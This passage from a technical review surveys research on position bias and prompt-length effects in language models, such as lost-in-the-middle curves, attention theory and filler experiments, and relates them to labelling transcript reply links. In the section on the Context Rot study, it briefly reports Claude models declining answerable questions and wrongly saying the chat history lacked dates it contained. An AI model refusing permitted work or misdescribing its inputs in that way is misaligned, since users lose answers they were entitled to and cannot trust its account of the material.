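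We would expect a model that overlooked the most relevant document to fail to cite it, but a model can find the right passage and still misjudge how to reconcile it with the others. The curve may therefore partly reflect how models choose between competing passages, as well as whether they find the right one.

However, the analysis also counts questions that the model without reasoning got wrong in all five positions, and these have no position bias to remove. The percentages therefore explain why reasoning produces more correct answers, but not necessarily why it makes accuracy depend less on the passage's position.

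### Curves with other shapes

Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, tested models on prompts where the model needs about ten items instead of one. In their main task, the prompt is a table of people, about 32,000 tokens long, and the model has to list the ten who come from a certain country. They divided the table into 16 equal segments and moved the ten entries together from one segment to the next. The score is the share of the ten people that the model lists.

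WizardLM-2, an open model, had an extreme U-shaped curve. It listed 85.5% of the entries when they were in the first segment, 1.5% when they were in the thirteenth and 90% when they were in the last. GPT-4o-mini never fell below 96%. GLM did worst at the end, where it scored 86%, down from 100% at the start. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect through most of the first half and then dropped to 45% in the eleventh segment. In a programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst when the documentation it needed was in the fourth segment (74%), and it scored between 80% and 85% throughout the second half. Each task had at most 20 questions, so the exact location of a dip means little. But a fall from 99.5% to 45% is too large to be noise, and "the middle is worst" is a poor description of several of these models.

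Position can matter in very short prompts too. Li and colleagues moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions between options A, B, C and D, and found that models generally did best when it was A. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.9 points lower when the correct answer moved from A to B. GPT-5.2's gap was between 2.2 and 8.1 points, depending on the prompt. Four short options are too little text for length to be the cause, so this looks like a bias toward certain answers. A model labelling reply links could have a similar bias, for instance toward the line just above, whatever the length of the transcript.

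The shape also depends on the task. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six languages. For questions that one paragraph answers, accuracy formed another U only about two points deep. The published scores, averaged over the models, are 74.9% when the paragraph is near the beginning of the report, 72.5% when it is in the middle and 73.5% when it is near the end.

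Their second task gave a different result. They removed sentences from a report, and the model had to fill each blank from a list of sentences that included false candidates. In the scores in their appendix, only four of the 12 models did best on blanks in the middle, including GPT-5, which averaged 25.8% at the beginning, 33.8% in the middle and 31.4% at the end. The other eight did best at the beginning, although they write that most models did best in the middle.

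Both patterns could reflect content as well as position, because the researchers grouped the passages by where they naturally occur instead of moving them. Sentences at the beginning and end of a report tend to share a summarising style and are easy to mix up. Sentences in the middle more often state particular facts, which a model can match to names in the surrounding text. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute the peak in the middle to this difference and warn against taking the peak as a sign that models understand the middle well.

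One experiment moved the instructions and the list of candidate sentences from their usual place after the report to the beginning or middle. This raised accuracy on nearby blanks and lowered it on distant ones. So accuracy depends on the distance between the evidence and the question, as well as on the evidence's place in the prompt.

### Several facts and the distance between them

Many tasks need more than one passage. A model has to relate at least two lines to choose the parent of an utterance, and combine dozens to summarise a meeting. Tian and colleagues tested this by varying the spacing between the ten entries in the table, from adjacent to evenly spread across the whole table, about 3,600 tokens apart. By their formula, the smallest spacing above zero is about 240 tokens.

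| Model | Worst and best segment, entries together | Entries together | About 240 tokens apart | Evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99.5 to 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 to 100 | 100 | 84.5 | 80 |
| Claude Haiku | 91.5 to 99.5 | 100 | 74 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.5 to 100 | 100 | 81 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45 to 99.5 | 95 | 39 | 42.5 |

Spacing the entries apart hurt performance much more than moving them as a block. Claude Haiku lost at most 8 points when the block moved, but 26 when a little over 200 tokens separated each entry from the next. Larger models mostly performed well wherever the block was placed, but size helped much less when the entries were spaced apart.

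For four of the five models in the table, performance fell more when the gap between entries grew from 0 to 240 tokens than over all the later increases combined, and the two Qwen models did no worse with the entries fully spread out than at 240 tokens. Tian and colleagues attribute the loss to distance, but then it should have kept growing as the entries moved further apart. A simpler explanation is that adjacent entries make the task easy, because a model that has found one can copy the next nine lines, whereas scattered entries require ten separate searches. Gemini 1.5 Flash declined more gradually, which fits a real effect of distance better.

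Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, used questions that require connecting facts from two, three or four documents out of 20, so copying a block of lines wouldn't help. GPT-3.5-Turbo and a small open model were generally more accurate when the needed documents were adjacent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy in most cases, but the differences between positions remained. This is less hopeful than the result for DeepSeek's reasoning mode, but these models are much older and had no training in long reasoning. Replacing each document with a short summary evened out accuracy across positions but lowered it overall.

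The researchers tested only nine of the 190 possible pairs of positions for two documents, and nine of the 4,845 possible sets of positions for four. Their averages for "adjacent" and "separated" may therefore partly reflect which positions they chose.

On the United Nations reports, by contrast, models did better when the relevant paragraphs were far apart. For questions that need two paragraphs, averaging the published scores of the 12 models gives an accuracy of 76.1% when one paragraph was near the beginning and the other near the end, 70.7% when both were near the beginning and 68.1% when both were near the end. The questions differed between these groups, so this doesn't show that distance helps. But other differences between the questions more than offset any harm from distance.

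### From documents to conversations

These experiments differ greatly from labelling a transcript. In the Wikipedia test, the prompt contains a question that shares names and words with the passage that answers it. In whole-transcript prompting, the model has to label every utterance, so there is no single passage to find, and the instructions don't single out any one utterance, such as utterance 112.

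*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) suggests that this difference may matter. Coding agents are programs in which a language model writes and edits software, and users can give them standing rules in a file. The study placed a rule at five positions in such a file and found no U-shaped pattern in how often the agent obeyed it (p = 0.94 for the curved component). One tentative explanation in the study is that the lost-in-the-middle effect is strongest when a question has a single passage to retrieve, whereas a standing rule has no question attached. The study could also have missed a small U, so this is weak evidence. But labelling instructions such as "link a resumed remark to the speaker's earlier line" are also standing rules, which the model has to apply throughout the transcript.

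The blank-filling task is closer to a transcript, since a report has several blanks and the model has to put the right sentence in each. In English, GPT-5 filled 52.9% of the blanks correctly. It filled 21.5% with a sentence that belonged elsewhere in the report and 8.2% with a false candidate, and left the rest empty. The sentences in a report have similar content, so the misplaced sentences aren't necessarily errors about position, like the misaligned labels discussed earlier. But they show that a model can pick a genuine sentence and still put it in the wrong blank, which a test with one question can't detect.

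The Wikipedia passages are also independent of one another, so an experimenter can rearrange them without changing the answer, whereas rearranging a conversation changes what it means. If Tom's "a second adult to sit at the back" came before Mara asked about the coach, it would start a new thread instead of answering her. An utterance such as "Yeah" depends entirely on the utterances around it, while a document can be understood on its own.

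A reply link, however, needs only local evidence. In the thread-labelling corpus, a parent is typically 35 to 55 tokens back, and even the longest links span only about 250 tokens. The utterance and its parent are therefore close together wherever they are in the transcript, much like the block of table entries that most of the stronger models could find anywhere. Spacing should harm summaries, or answers to questions that draw on an entire meeting, more than it harms reply links.

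The sizes of the losses are also hard to match. GPT-4.1's loss of 55 points on reply links is an average over every position, whereas the 2023 curve dropped by just over 20 points at its lowest, so its average loss was smaller. The models in the thread-labelling study were released between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5.2, and at least one of them was already close to the newer results on simple retrieval. GPT-4o-mini varied by only 4 points in a table about nine times as long as a transcript.

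The results for the reasoning models in that study are also hard to reconcile with the position explanation. If reasoning nearly removes position bias, o3-mini and o1-mini should have done much better on whole transcripts than models that don't reason before answering, but they did about as badly as GPT-4.1. Reasoning may help with one question but not with 197 at once, since the model can hardly work through every utterance at length. In that case, the number of labels would contribute as much as position to the poor results.

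### A position test for transcripts

None of these experiments measures how accuracy on a conversation depends on the position of the utterance. A simple test of this would give the model the whole transcript with numbered lines and ask for the reply link of one utterance per call. After 197 calls, the researcher could plot accuracy against utterance number.

Asking for one label per call reduces the workload and also keeps the last utterance near the end of the text. When a model labels a whole transcript in one reply, it has already written 196 lines after the transcript by the time it reaches utterance 197, so the last utterance is no longer near the end. Even a model with a strong recency bias might then do no better on the final utterances, and a plot of its errors would not show the U shape.

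The plot would still mix position with content, as the United Nations scores do. People open a meeting differently from how they discuss its business, and early utterances have fewer possible parents. A better version would keep the same utterance and change where the excerpt starts and ends. For example, utterance 100 in a transcript of 197 would be last in an excerpt from 1 to 100, in the middle of one from 51 to 150, and twentieth in one from 81 to 180. Each excerpt has 100 utterances in their original order and includes the parent, which is never more than 14 lines back. The instructions could limit the choice to those 14 lines to keep the number of possible parents the same.

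If the lost-in-the-middle effect causes the failure on whole transcripts, accuracy on utterance 100 should fall steeply when the excerpt puts it in the middle and recover when the excerpt puts it last. Results for recent models on documents suggest a difference of a few points between positions. If accuracy stayed near 66% wherever the utterance appeared, position could not explain much of the loss, and repeating the test with longer excerpts would show whether length could explain it.

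## Mathematical explanations of weak use of the middle

Accuracy curves show that models have a position bias but not where it comes from. Some researchers derive it from the design of the transformer, and others from the tasks that models learn in training. A bias built into the network should appear in any prompt, including a transcript, whereas a learned bias should depend on how closely the task resembles the training data.

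### Averaging and residual connections

The architectural explanation starts with an untrained network, whose parameters are random. Its queries and keys are unrelated, so the attention scores are all close to zero and softmax gives every permitted position about the same weight. Because of the causal mask, the output at position i is close to the average of the values at positions 1 to i. If the weights are exactly equal, they form the Cesàro matrix, in which row i has 1/i in its first i places and zeros after that.

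With one layer of averaging, the last token of a four-token prompt gives every token the same weight, 1/4. After that layer, token 1 makes up all of position 1, half of position 2, a third of position 3 and a quarter of position 4. A second layer averages these four positions, which gives token 1 a weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or about 0.52. Token 4 appears only in position 4, where it makes up a quarter, so its weight is 1/4 of 1/4, or about 0.06.

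Real networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so part of every vector passes through unchanged. Suppose each new vector is half the old vector and half the average. After one layer, position 4 is 5/8 token 4 and 1/8 each of the other tokens. After two layers, token 4's weight in position 4 is 5/8 × 5/8, or 0.39. Token 1 makes up 1, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8 of the four positions after the first layer. Its weight in position 4 after the second layer is half of 1/8 plus half of the average of those four shares, or 0.26.

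| Weights at the last position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, averaging only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers, averaging only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, half residual and half averaging | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The bottom row is a U shape in an untrained network. It is only an illustration, and the equal split between residual and averaging is arbitrary. The U is also lopsided. The weights fall from token 1 to token 3 and rise only at the last token, so the lowest point is just before the end, not in the middle.

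### The valley before and after training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extends this calculation to any number of layers and very long prompts. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With H layers of averaging and no residual connections, the token's influence on the last position is

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

on a scale where 1 means that every position counts equally. For two or more layers, the influence grows without limit towards the start, and with many layers it becomes tiny everywhere else. Halfway through the prompt, it is about 0.69 with two layers and about 10⁻²⁶ with 24. Residual connections raise this floor, because information can skip layers, and they add a spike at the final token. The spike's weight is (1 − α)^H, where α is the share that each layer takes from the average.

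Chowdhury checked the formula on an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, by measuring how strongly a tiny change to each input token would affect the output at the last position. The prompts were 2,048 tokens long. The formula ranked the positions almost exactly as the measurements did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing rotary position embedding barely changed the profile, and the rank correlation was again 0.99. The theory predicts this, since rotating random vectors produces other random vectors. Untrained GPT-2 models of two sizes, which use absolute positional encoding, had the same U shape.

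The trained version of Qwen2-0.5B still had a U-shaped curve. Its highest point was about 100 times its lowest before training and about 1,000 times after, so Chowdhury concludes that standard training does not remove the dip in the middle. In a second experiment, the middle of the curve never rose during a new network's first 100 training steps. But 100 steps of 2,048 tokens are a tiny fraction of normal training, so the comparison of Qwen2-0.5B before and after training is better evidence.

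Training did spread the spike at the final token backwards over the last 10 to 15% of the prompt, and it added new spikes at the boundaries between documents. The first change matters because tests for the lost-in-the-middle effect move whole passages, not single tokens. The last passage has an advantage only if the curve rises over a broad stretch at the end, and in Chowdhury's measurements it did so only with training.

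### Why trained models don't collapse onto the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, without residual connections, all the weight ends up on the first token as attention layers are added. This happens because influence, traced backwards through each layer, leads from a position to itself or to an earlier one. Softmax never gives a permitted position a weight of exactly zero, so every path has some chance of reaching token 1, and no path can leave it.

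The theorem offers an explanation for attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The first token of a prompt is usually one. Wu and colleagues proved that in networks where every position can use all of the first K tokens, the weight gathers on those K tokens together. Earlier experiments had found sinks in the same places.

Trained models have sinks but don't collapse completely, and Wu and colleagues left this as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, address it by letting the balance between attention and the residual connection vary from layer to layer:

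Rₜ = (1 − λₜ)I + λₜAₜ

Here Aₜ contains the attention weights of layer t, I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and λₜ is the share of the layer's output that comes from attention. Multiplying the matrices for all the layers gives each token's total influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that, as the number of layers grows without limit, later tokens keep some of their influence if the sum of the shares stays finite, but all the influence shifts to the first token if that sum also grows without limit.

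Residual connections therefore don't prevent collapse by themselves. With the half-and-half split in the example above, the last token's direct share is 0.39 after two layers with a four-token prompt, but it would be about one part in 17 million after 24 layers with a long prompt.

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the theory by measuring λₜ in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and comparing the predicted influence of each position with the measured influence. They scored the mismatch from 0 (identical profiles) to 1 (all weight at opposite ends). On prompts of 256 tokens, the average mismatch was 0.62 when the prediction used attention alone, 0.60 when it used a fixed half-and-half split, and 0.09 when it used the measured shares. At 2,048 tokens, the mismatch with the measured shares was between 0.04 and 0.16.

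The researchers also tested the theory's predictions about altered models, which makes it less likely that the good fit was luck. They strengthened or weakened the output of every attention layer by 20% in six models. The theory correctly predicted the direction of all 24 changes in influence at the beginning and end of the prompt, although four were too small to distinguish from zero.

This is strong evidence about how influence travels through a trained network, but weaker evidence about what causes the U shape. The shares come from trained models, and so do the attention patterns for models with rotary embedding. Chowdhury calls an earlier version of the theory partly circular for this reason.

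The theories also differ on what causes the right arm of the U, the advantage of recent tokens. Chowdhury attributes it to residual connections. Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026), in *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon*, prove that a U appears in a simplified network where this advantage comes from positional encoding. Herasimchyk and colleagues include both residual connections and positional encoding, but they construct a three-token case that satisfies their assumptions about the mask and still gives the middle token 84% of the weight. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, find that neither the mask nor the residual connections alone forces a U. A transformer's design therefore makes a U likely but doesn't guarantee one.

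The bias towards the start of the input may be weaker in short prompts than the theorems suggest. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how much each input position contributes to the next-word prediction at each layer. The preference for recent words grew steadily with depth, while the preference for early words was slight and faded, although the mask should strengthen it. These results don't refute the theorems, which describe total influence, a different measure from the one used in the paper.

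### Recall demands in training

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, argue that the curve is an adaptation to the tasks a model is trained on. They distinguish tasks that require information from anywhere in the text, a long-term memory demand, from tasks that mostly require the last few items, a short-term demand. People who memorise word lists also recall the beginning and end best, and psychologists have explained this as a sensible response to such demands.

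They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In running span, it had to repeat only the last one to seven words. A third task required both.

After training on free recall alone, the models remembered nearly everything but tended to start from the beginning of the list. Training on running span produced better recall of later words. Training on both tasks gave the GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve. Llama-3.2 1B, the largest of the three, still recalled almost the whole list, and the combined training only made it tend to start from either end. The models showed the same pattern when filling gaps in strings of random symbols, again with a much smaller U for Llama.

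Architecture still matters in this account. A recurrent network, which reads strictly from left to right, also favoured the beginning in free recall, but T5, whose encoder lets every position use the whole input, did not. Salvatore and colleagues also disrupted the attention layers that contained strong sinks. Free recall got worse, most of all for the first word, while running span hardly changed. On the combined task, the GPT-2 models no longer showed a U-shaped curve. This suggests that sinks help models recall a whole list, although the intervention disrupted entire layers, which may have other functions.

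Both explanations therefore imply that reading in one direction favours the beginning. They differ on whether a U requires a particular kind of training. Wu and colleagues' experiments with small networks support the view that it does. Each network was given eight labelled items and had to output the label of the one that matched a query. When the answer was equally likely to be in any position during training, deeper networks favoured early items but no U appeared. A U appeared only when the training answers were always either first or last, and only in networks with positional encoding.

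Training can even reverse the direction of the bias. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) examines retrievers, models that turn passages into vectors so that a search program can compare them with a query. It compares versions of one small retriever trained on passages with the relevant text in different places. The version trained with that text at the beginning scored 0.672 when the answer came early and 0.407 when it came late, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The version trained with it at the end scored 0.415 when the answer came early and 0.702 when it came late.

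### From influence to accuracy

None of the architectural theories predicts how many answers a model will get right. Chowdhury states that the measured influence is not retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between the two to future work. Influence can vary far more than accuracy. It varied by a factor of about 1,000 in the small trained Qwen2, whereas the accuracy of GPT-5.2 varied by only two or three points in the test by Li and colleagues.

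Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, offer a simple way to connect them. They treat the evidence that an attention operation has for a document as a sum:

evidence = β × content match + u(position)

The position term matters only if it can outweigh the difference in content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right document scores 5 points higher than the others on content and that position adds at most 2 points. The right document scores highest overall wherever it is. If its lead on content is only 1 point, another document outscores it when it is in the worst positions. A better model can therefore have a flat accuracy curve even if it keeps its built-in position bias, because it recognises the right content more clearly. Reasoning may also help, since a model that copies a relevant line into its intermediate steps puts a copy of it close to the answer.

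Ma and colleagues also tested whether training could remove the valley. They gave models 20 documents in random order, with the answer equally likely to be in any of them, and trained the models to reply as they had when they saw the answer document alone. For Vicuna-7B, an older open model, this took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes. The training adjusted added weights equal to 0.25% of the model's size.

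| Place of the answer among 20 documents | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B before, % correct | 58.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 58.0 |
| Vicuna-7B after, % correct | 55.1 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 65.7 |

After a short period of training, the valley disappeared, and average and worst-position accuracy rose in all six models that Ma and colleagues tested. The valley is therefore not a fixed limit, even if ordinary training leaves it in place. But Vicuna's new accuracy curve slopes upwards towards the end. They traced this slope to rotary embedding, because reducing the rotation between positions flattened it. The architecture still produced a bias, but the training changed how that bias affected accuracy. Methods that recalibrate attention also rely on being able to change this effect, but they don't retrain the model.

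This account predicts that position affects reply links most where the content gives little guidance. "Twenty-six, two of them vegetarian" clearly answers a question about packed lunches, so a model should link it fairly reliably anywhere in a transcript. A resumed remark such as "a second adult to sit at the back" has a weaker connection to its parent, so being in the middle should make it harder to link correctly.

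### Predictions for 3,500 and 100,000 tokens

The theories were not written with transcripts in mind, but most of them imply something about the effect of length.

| Theory | 3,500 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging with residual connections, no training | influence falls from the first token to the second-last, then jumps at the last | same shape when plotted by fraction of the prompt |
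| Attention without residual connections | nearly all influence reaches the first tokens after roughly 8 layers | the same after roughly 12 layers |
| Residual shares measured in trained models | broad U, a little beyond the longest prompts tested | shares would need measuring at this length |
| Simplified network with positional encoding | U-shaped retrieval | U-shaped retrieval, with a signal about 29 times weaker |
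| Mixed recall demands in training | U if training rewarded both kinds of recall, shallower in larger models | no specific effect of length |

The layer counts in the second row follow from the averaging model. In that model, each layer steps back to a random point between the current position and the start, which divides the position by about 2.7 on (geometric) average. Reaching position 1 takes about 8 steps from position 3,500 and about 12 from position 100,000. Large models have dozens of layers, so the theory predicts collapse at both lengths, but it is wrong at the lengths that Herasimchyk and colleagues tested.

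Only the mechanism in the fourth row predicts a substantial length effect. In the model that Duerinckx and colleagues analyse, the part of the retrieval score above chance is proportional to 1/N for a prompt of N tokens, at every relative position. Making the prompt 29 times longer therefore divides that part of the score by 29. Real language models can find a planted sentence among a million tokens, so they evidently don't follow this rule. But the analysis shows that one mechanism can produce both a position bias and a length effect.

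Wu and colleagues prove that the slowest components of rotary embedding weaken attention with distance, but their proof holds only while the total rotation stays below half a turn. At the typical rate they give, about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, that limits it to prompts of up to about 31,000 tokens. The proof therefore covers the shorter transcript, where the weakening is slight, but not the longer one.

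In whole-transcript prompting, the growing reply also changes which text is in the middle. Suppose the model favours the last 10 to 15% of the sequence, as the small trained Qwen2 does. After 400 to 600 tokens of reply to a 3,500-token transcript, that stretch contains only the model's own labels. If the instructions come first, they occupy the favoured beginning, and the whole transcript is in the middle. Position bias could then lower accuracy on nearly every utterance instead of just the central ones. It still wouldn't explain a loss of 55 points, because the dip in the middle is shallow in recent models. The proportions would be the same at 100,000 tokens, because the list of labels grows with the transcript, so any further loss at that length would need another explanation.

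In a sliding window of 350 tokens, the utterance to label and its parent typically both fall within roughly the last 10 to 15%. Adding the earlier conversation in front would keep both close to the end. If the part of the prompt that the model favours is a fixed fraction of the whole, accuracy on that one label should therefore hardly change. A large drop would suggest that the cause is the prompt's length rather than the utterances' position.

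## Experiments that lengthen the prompt and leave the task unchanged

Researchers measure the effect of prompt length by adding text irrelevant to the task and checking whether accuracy falls. But the added text can also distract the model and separate the needed information from the question. Du and colleagues tried to remove these side effects one at a time.

### Filler between the evidence and the question

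One experiment uses problems that models can usually solve, each split into evidence and a question. In one artificial task, the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three. The other problems come from standard tests: school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). The prompt gives the evidence first, then up to 30,000 tokens of essays by the investor Paul Graham, then the question. The evidence and the question are therefore at the two ends, where the U-shaped curve is highest.

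In a separate call, the model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference from the original scored zero. With 30,000 tokens of essays, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as many as it did without the essays. Yet its accuracy fell by 24.2 points, from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model lost more than half its advantage over guessing. Accuracy had already fallen by 21.4 points at 7,500 tokens.

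Recitation held up less well in Mistral-7B, the other open model, whose recitation score on the MMLU problems fell by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens. Reciting is also easier than answering in one respect, because each copied word helps the model find the next. On MMLU, the model must give the number of the correct option immediately, so it has to use the whole problem in one step. A model that can recite a problem may therefore still use it poorly when answering.

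### White space, masked filler and moved evidence

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with white space. They then masked the filler, setting the attention weight of every filler token to zero but still counting them when numbering positions. The model can then use only the evidence and the question, as in the short prompt, so the filler can't distract it or dilute its attention. Finally, they put the white space before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question.

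These are Llama's losses at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points.

| Task | Score without filler | Essays between | White space between | Masked filler between | White space in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 96 | 85 | 48 | 50 | 20 |
| School maths | 88 | 12 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Multiple choice | 63 | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Programming | 57 | 48 | 32 | 50 | 18 |

Accuracy fell in every condition, and Du and colleagues conclude that length alone lowers it. The last column is their best evidence against a position effect, because the relevant text there is at the end of the prompt, still next to the question.

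The masked condition is harder to interpret. Llama and Mistral use rotary position embedding, in which only the differences between positions matter, so masked filler of any length in front of the whole prompt would change nothing. Masked filler between the evidence and the question changes only the distance between them. The masked condition therefore measures the effect of distance rather than length alone. Whole-transcript prompting also puts distance between an utterance and the place where the model writes its label.

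Du and colleagues also tested three closed models with white space between the evidence and the question. GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums and at most 8.5 points on any other task. Gemini 2.0 scored 6 to 9 points higher on school maths with the white space. Claude's accuracy on multiple choice fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, which is worse than guessing, so it probably often failed to give a valid option.

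Claude's published scores on the sums are probably a copying error. All four are identical to its programming scores, and they fit the 164 programming tasks, where 148 correct answers make 90.2%, whereas every other published score on the sums is a whole number. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and most of the models date from 2024.

Their proposed remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence, then start a new prompt containing only the recited text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% with no essays, so some of the benefit is unrelated to length. On two question-answering tasks from *RULER*, GPT-4o's largest gain was 4 points, at 32,000 tokens, and it gained about 2 points at 4,000 tokens. A sliding window also shortens the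 prompt, but doesn't require the model to select the evidence.

### Neutral text and competing text

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026), who was not involved in *Lost in the Middle*, repeated the masked test with two other open models and again found a loss. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points with 7,500 or more masked tokens.

Liu then compared masked filler with the same filler left visible. Each prompt contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the code. The filler is random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. At 32,000 tokens, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time with visible filler, but only 48% to 54% with masked filler. Both versions have the same number of tokens, so the token count can't be why accuracy falls by about half when the filler is hidden. Liu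 attributes the fall to the long gap in position numbers, which never occurs in training.

White space has a similar problem. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler. At 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked filler and 36.0% with white space. For this model, the two fillers that Du and colleagues chose for being harmless lowered the score more than visible text did. This doesn't account for all of their results, since Llama lost even more accuracy with essays than with white space. Liu also did not test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, and accepts that length may still harm reasoning in longer prompts.

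Statements in the same format as the evidence lowered accuracy much more than neutral text did. When such statements filled the prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Nearly all the measured harm came from statements that gave a different code for the same thing, such as another code for the river.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because nothing in a prompt with two codes for the river shows which is right. Guessing evenly between them would halve the probability of the intended code. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding one competing code cut that probability to about a quarter of its former value (as a geometric mean). The extra loss could come from diluted attention or from a preference for one of the codes, such as the latest.

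Liu also measured how much attention the model gave the evidence. In prompts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. Such a narrow range limits how much length could explain, but attention also explained more than length between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share of attention dropped to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. This is consistent with how softmax works, since a thousand tokens with low scores can receive less total weight than a few with high scores. These results are only correlational, because Liu didn't alter the attention to see whether the loss changed.

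A transcript rarely contains two contradictory answers to the same question, but it contains many similar lines, such as repeated questions and dozens of "Yeah"s. Adding more conversation therefore adds both tokens and lines that the model could confuse with the relevant one. If Liu is right, those lines cause most of the drop in performance.

### Long prompts and shorter reasoning

Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy when the whole problem comes after it. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages from Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 olympiad-level maths problems. All five reasoning models they tested did worse, with losses ranging from 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 9.8 for gpt-oss-120b. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini's score didn't change, three models lost between 1.5 and 3.6 points, and gpt-oss-120b lost 20.7.

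The models reasoned less when the prompt included the plays. On the olympiad problems, their reasoning was between 14% and 51% shorter. In Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the text up to the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, while the text after it, where the model checks its work, shrank by 36%. The plays didn't seem to confuse the models, which either dismissed them in a phrase or ignored them.

To test whether filler from Shakespeare's plays made Qwen3-32B stop reasoning sooner, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no Shakespeare in the prompt, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. The reasoning up to that point was the same, so the filler must have caused the difference.

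This is better evidence for a length effect than the masked test, because the filler is ordinary text and the problem is intact at the end of the prompt. Even a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on easier maths problems. But accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems, and linking "Yeah" to the line before it doesn't need long reasoning. Shorter reasoning might matter more for self-continuations and changes of topic, which even a model working with windows often gets wrong. It can't explain why GPT-4.1 fails on whole transcripts, because GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode.

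### Full and trimmed chat histories

*Context Rot*, a 2025 study by Hong, Troynikov and Huber at Chroma, tested 18 models on several long-prompt tasks. Chroma sells retrieval software, which selects relevant passages for a prompt, so the company benefits if shorter prompts work better. The study's most realistic comparison used 306 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. The models saw either the full chat history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the parts needed for the answer, about 300 tokens.

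Every model did better with the trimmed history than with the full one. Reasoning modes raised scores on both versions but didn't close the gap. The gap was widest for Anthropic's Claude models, largely because they often declined to answer. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes, it replied that the chat history didn't give the dates, although it did.

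This comparison has the same weakness as the one between whole transcripts and windows. Trimming shortens the prompt, but it also removes distractors and finds the relevant parts for the model. The trimmed histories were based on existing labels that marked the relevant passages, with some manual corrections, so part of the gain is due to human labelling.

In a more controlled experiment, Hong and colleagues hid one sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked models a question about it. The models did worse as the text grew, especially when the question shared little wording or meaning with the sentence. Length had this effect even though accuracy did not differ notably between the 11 positions tried for the sentence. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further.

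Hong and colleagues also found that models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order. They have no firm explanation. A sentence about writing advice may stand out less in a coherent essay, or coherent text may draw more of the model's attention. Either effect would hurt performance on transcripts, which are also coherent.

In their last task, the models had to copy a word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in the sequence. Accuracy fell as the sequence grew, and the models placed the different word correctly most often when it came early. Because the output is as long as the input, the errors could come from trouble with reading or with writing. But we would expect this pattern from a model that loses count, which would also put reply links on the wrong lines.

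### Cutting only the irrelevant text

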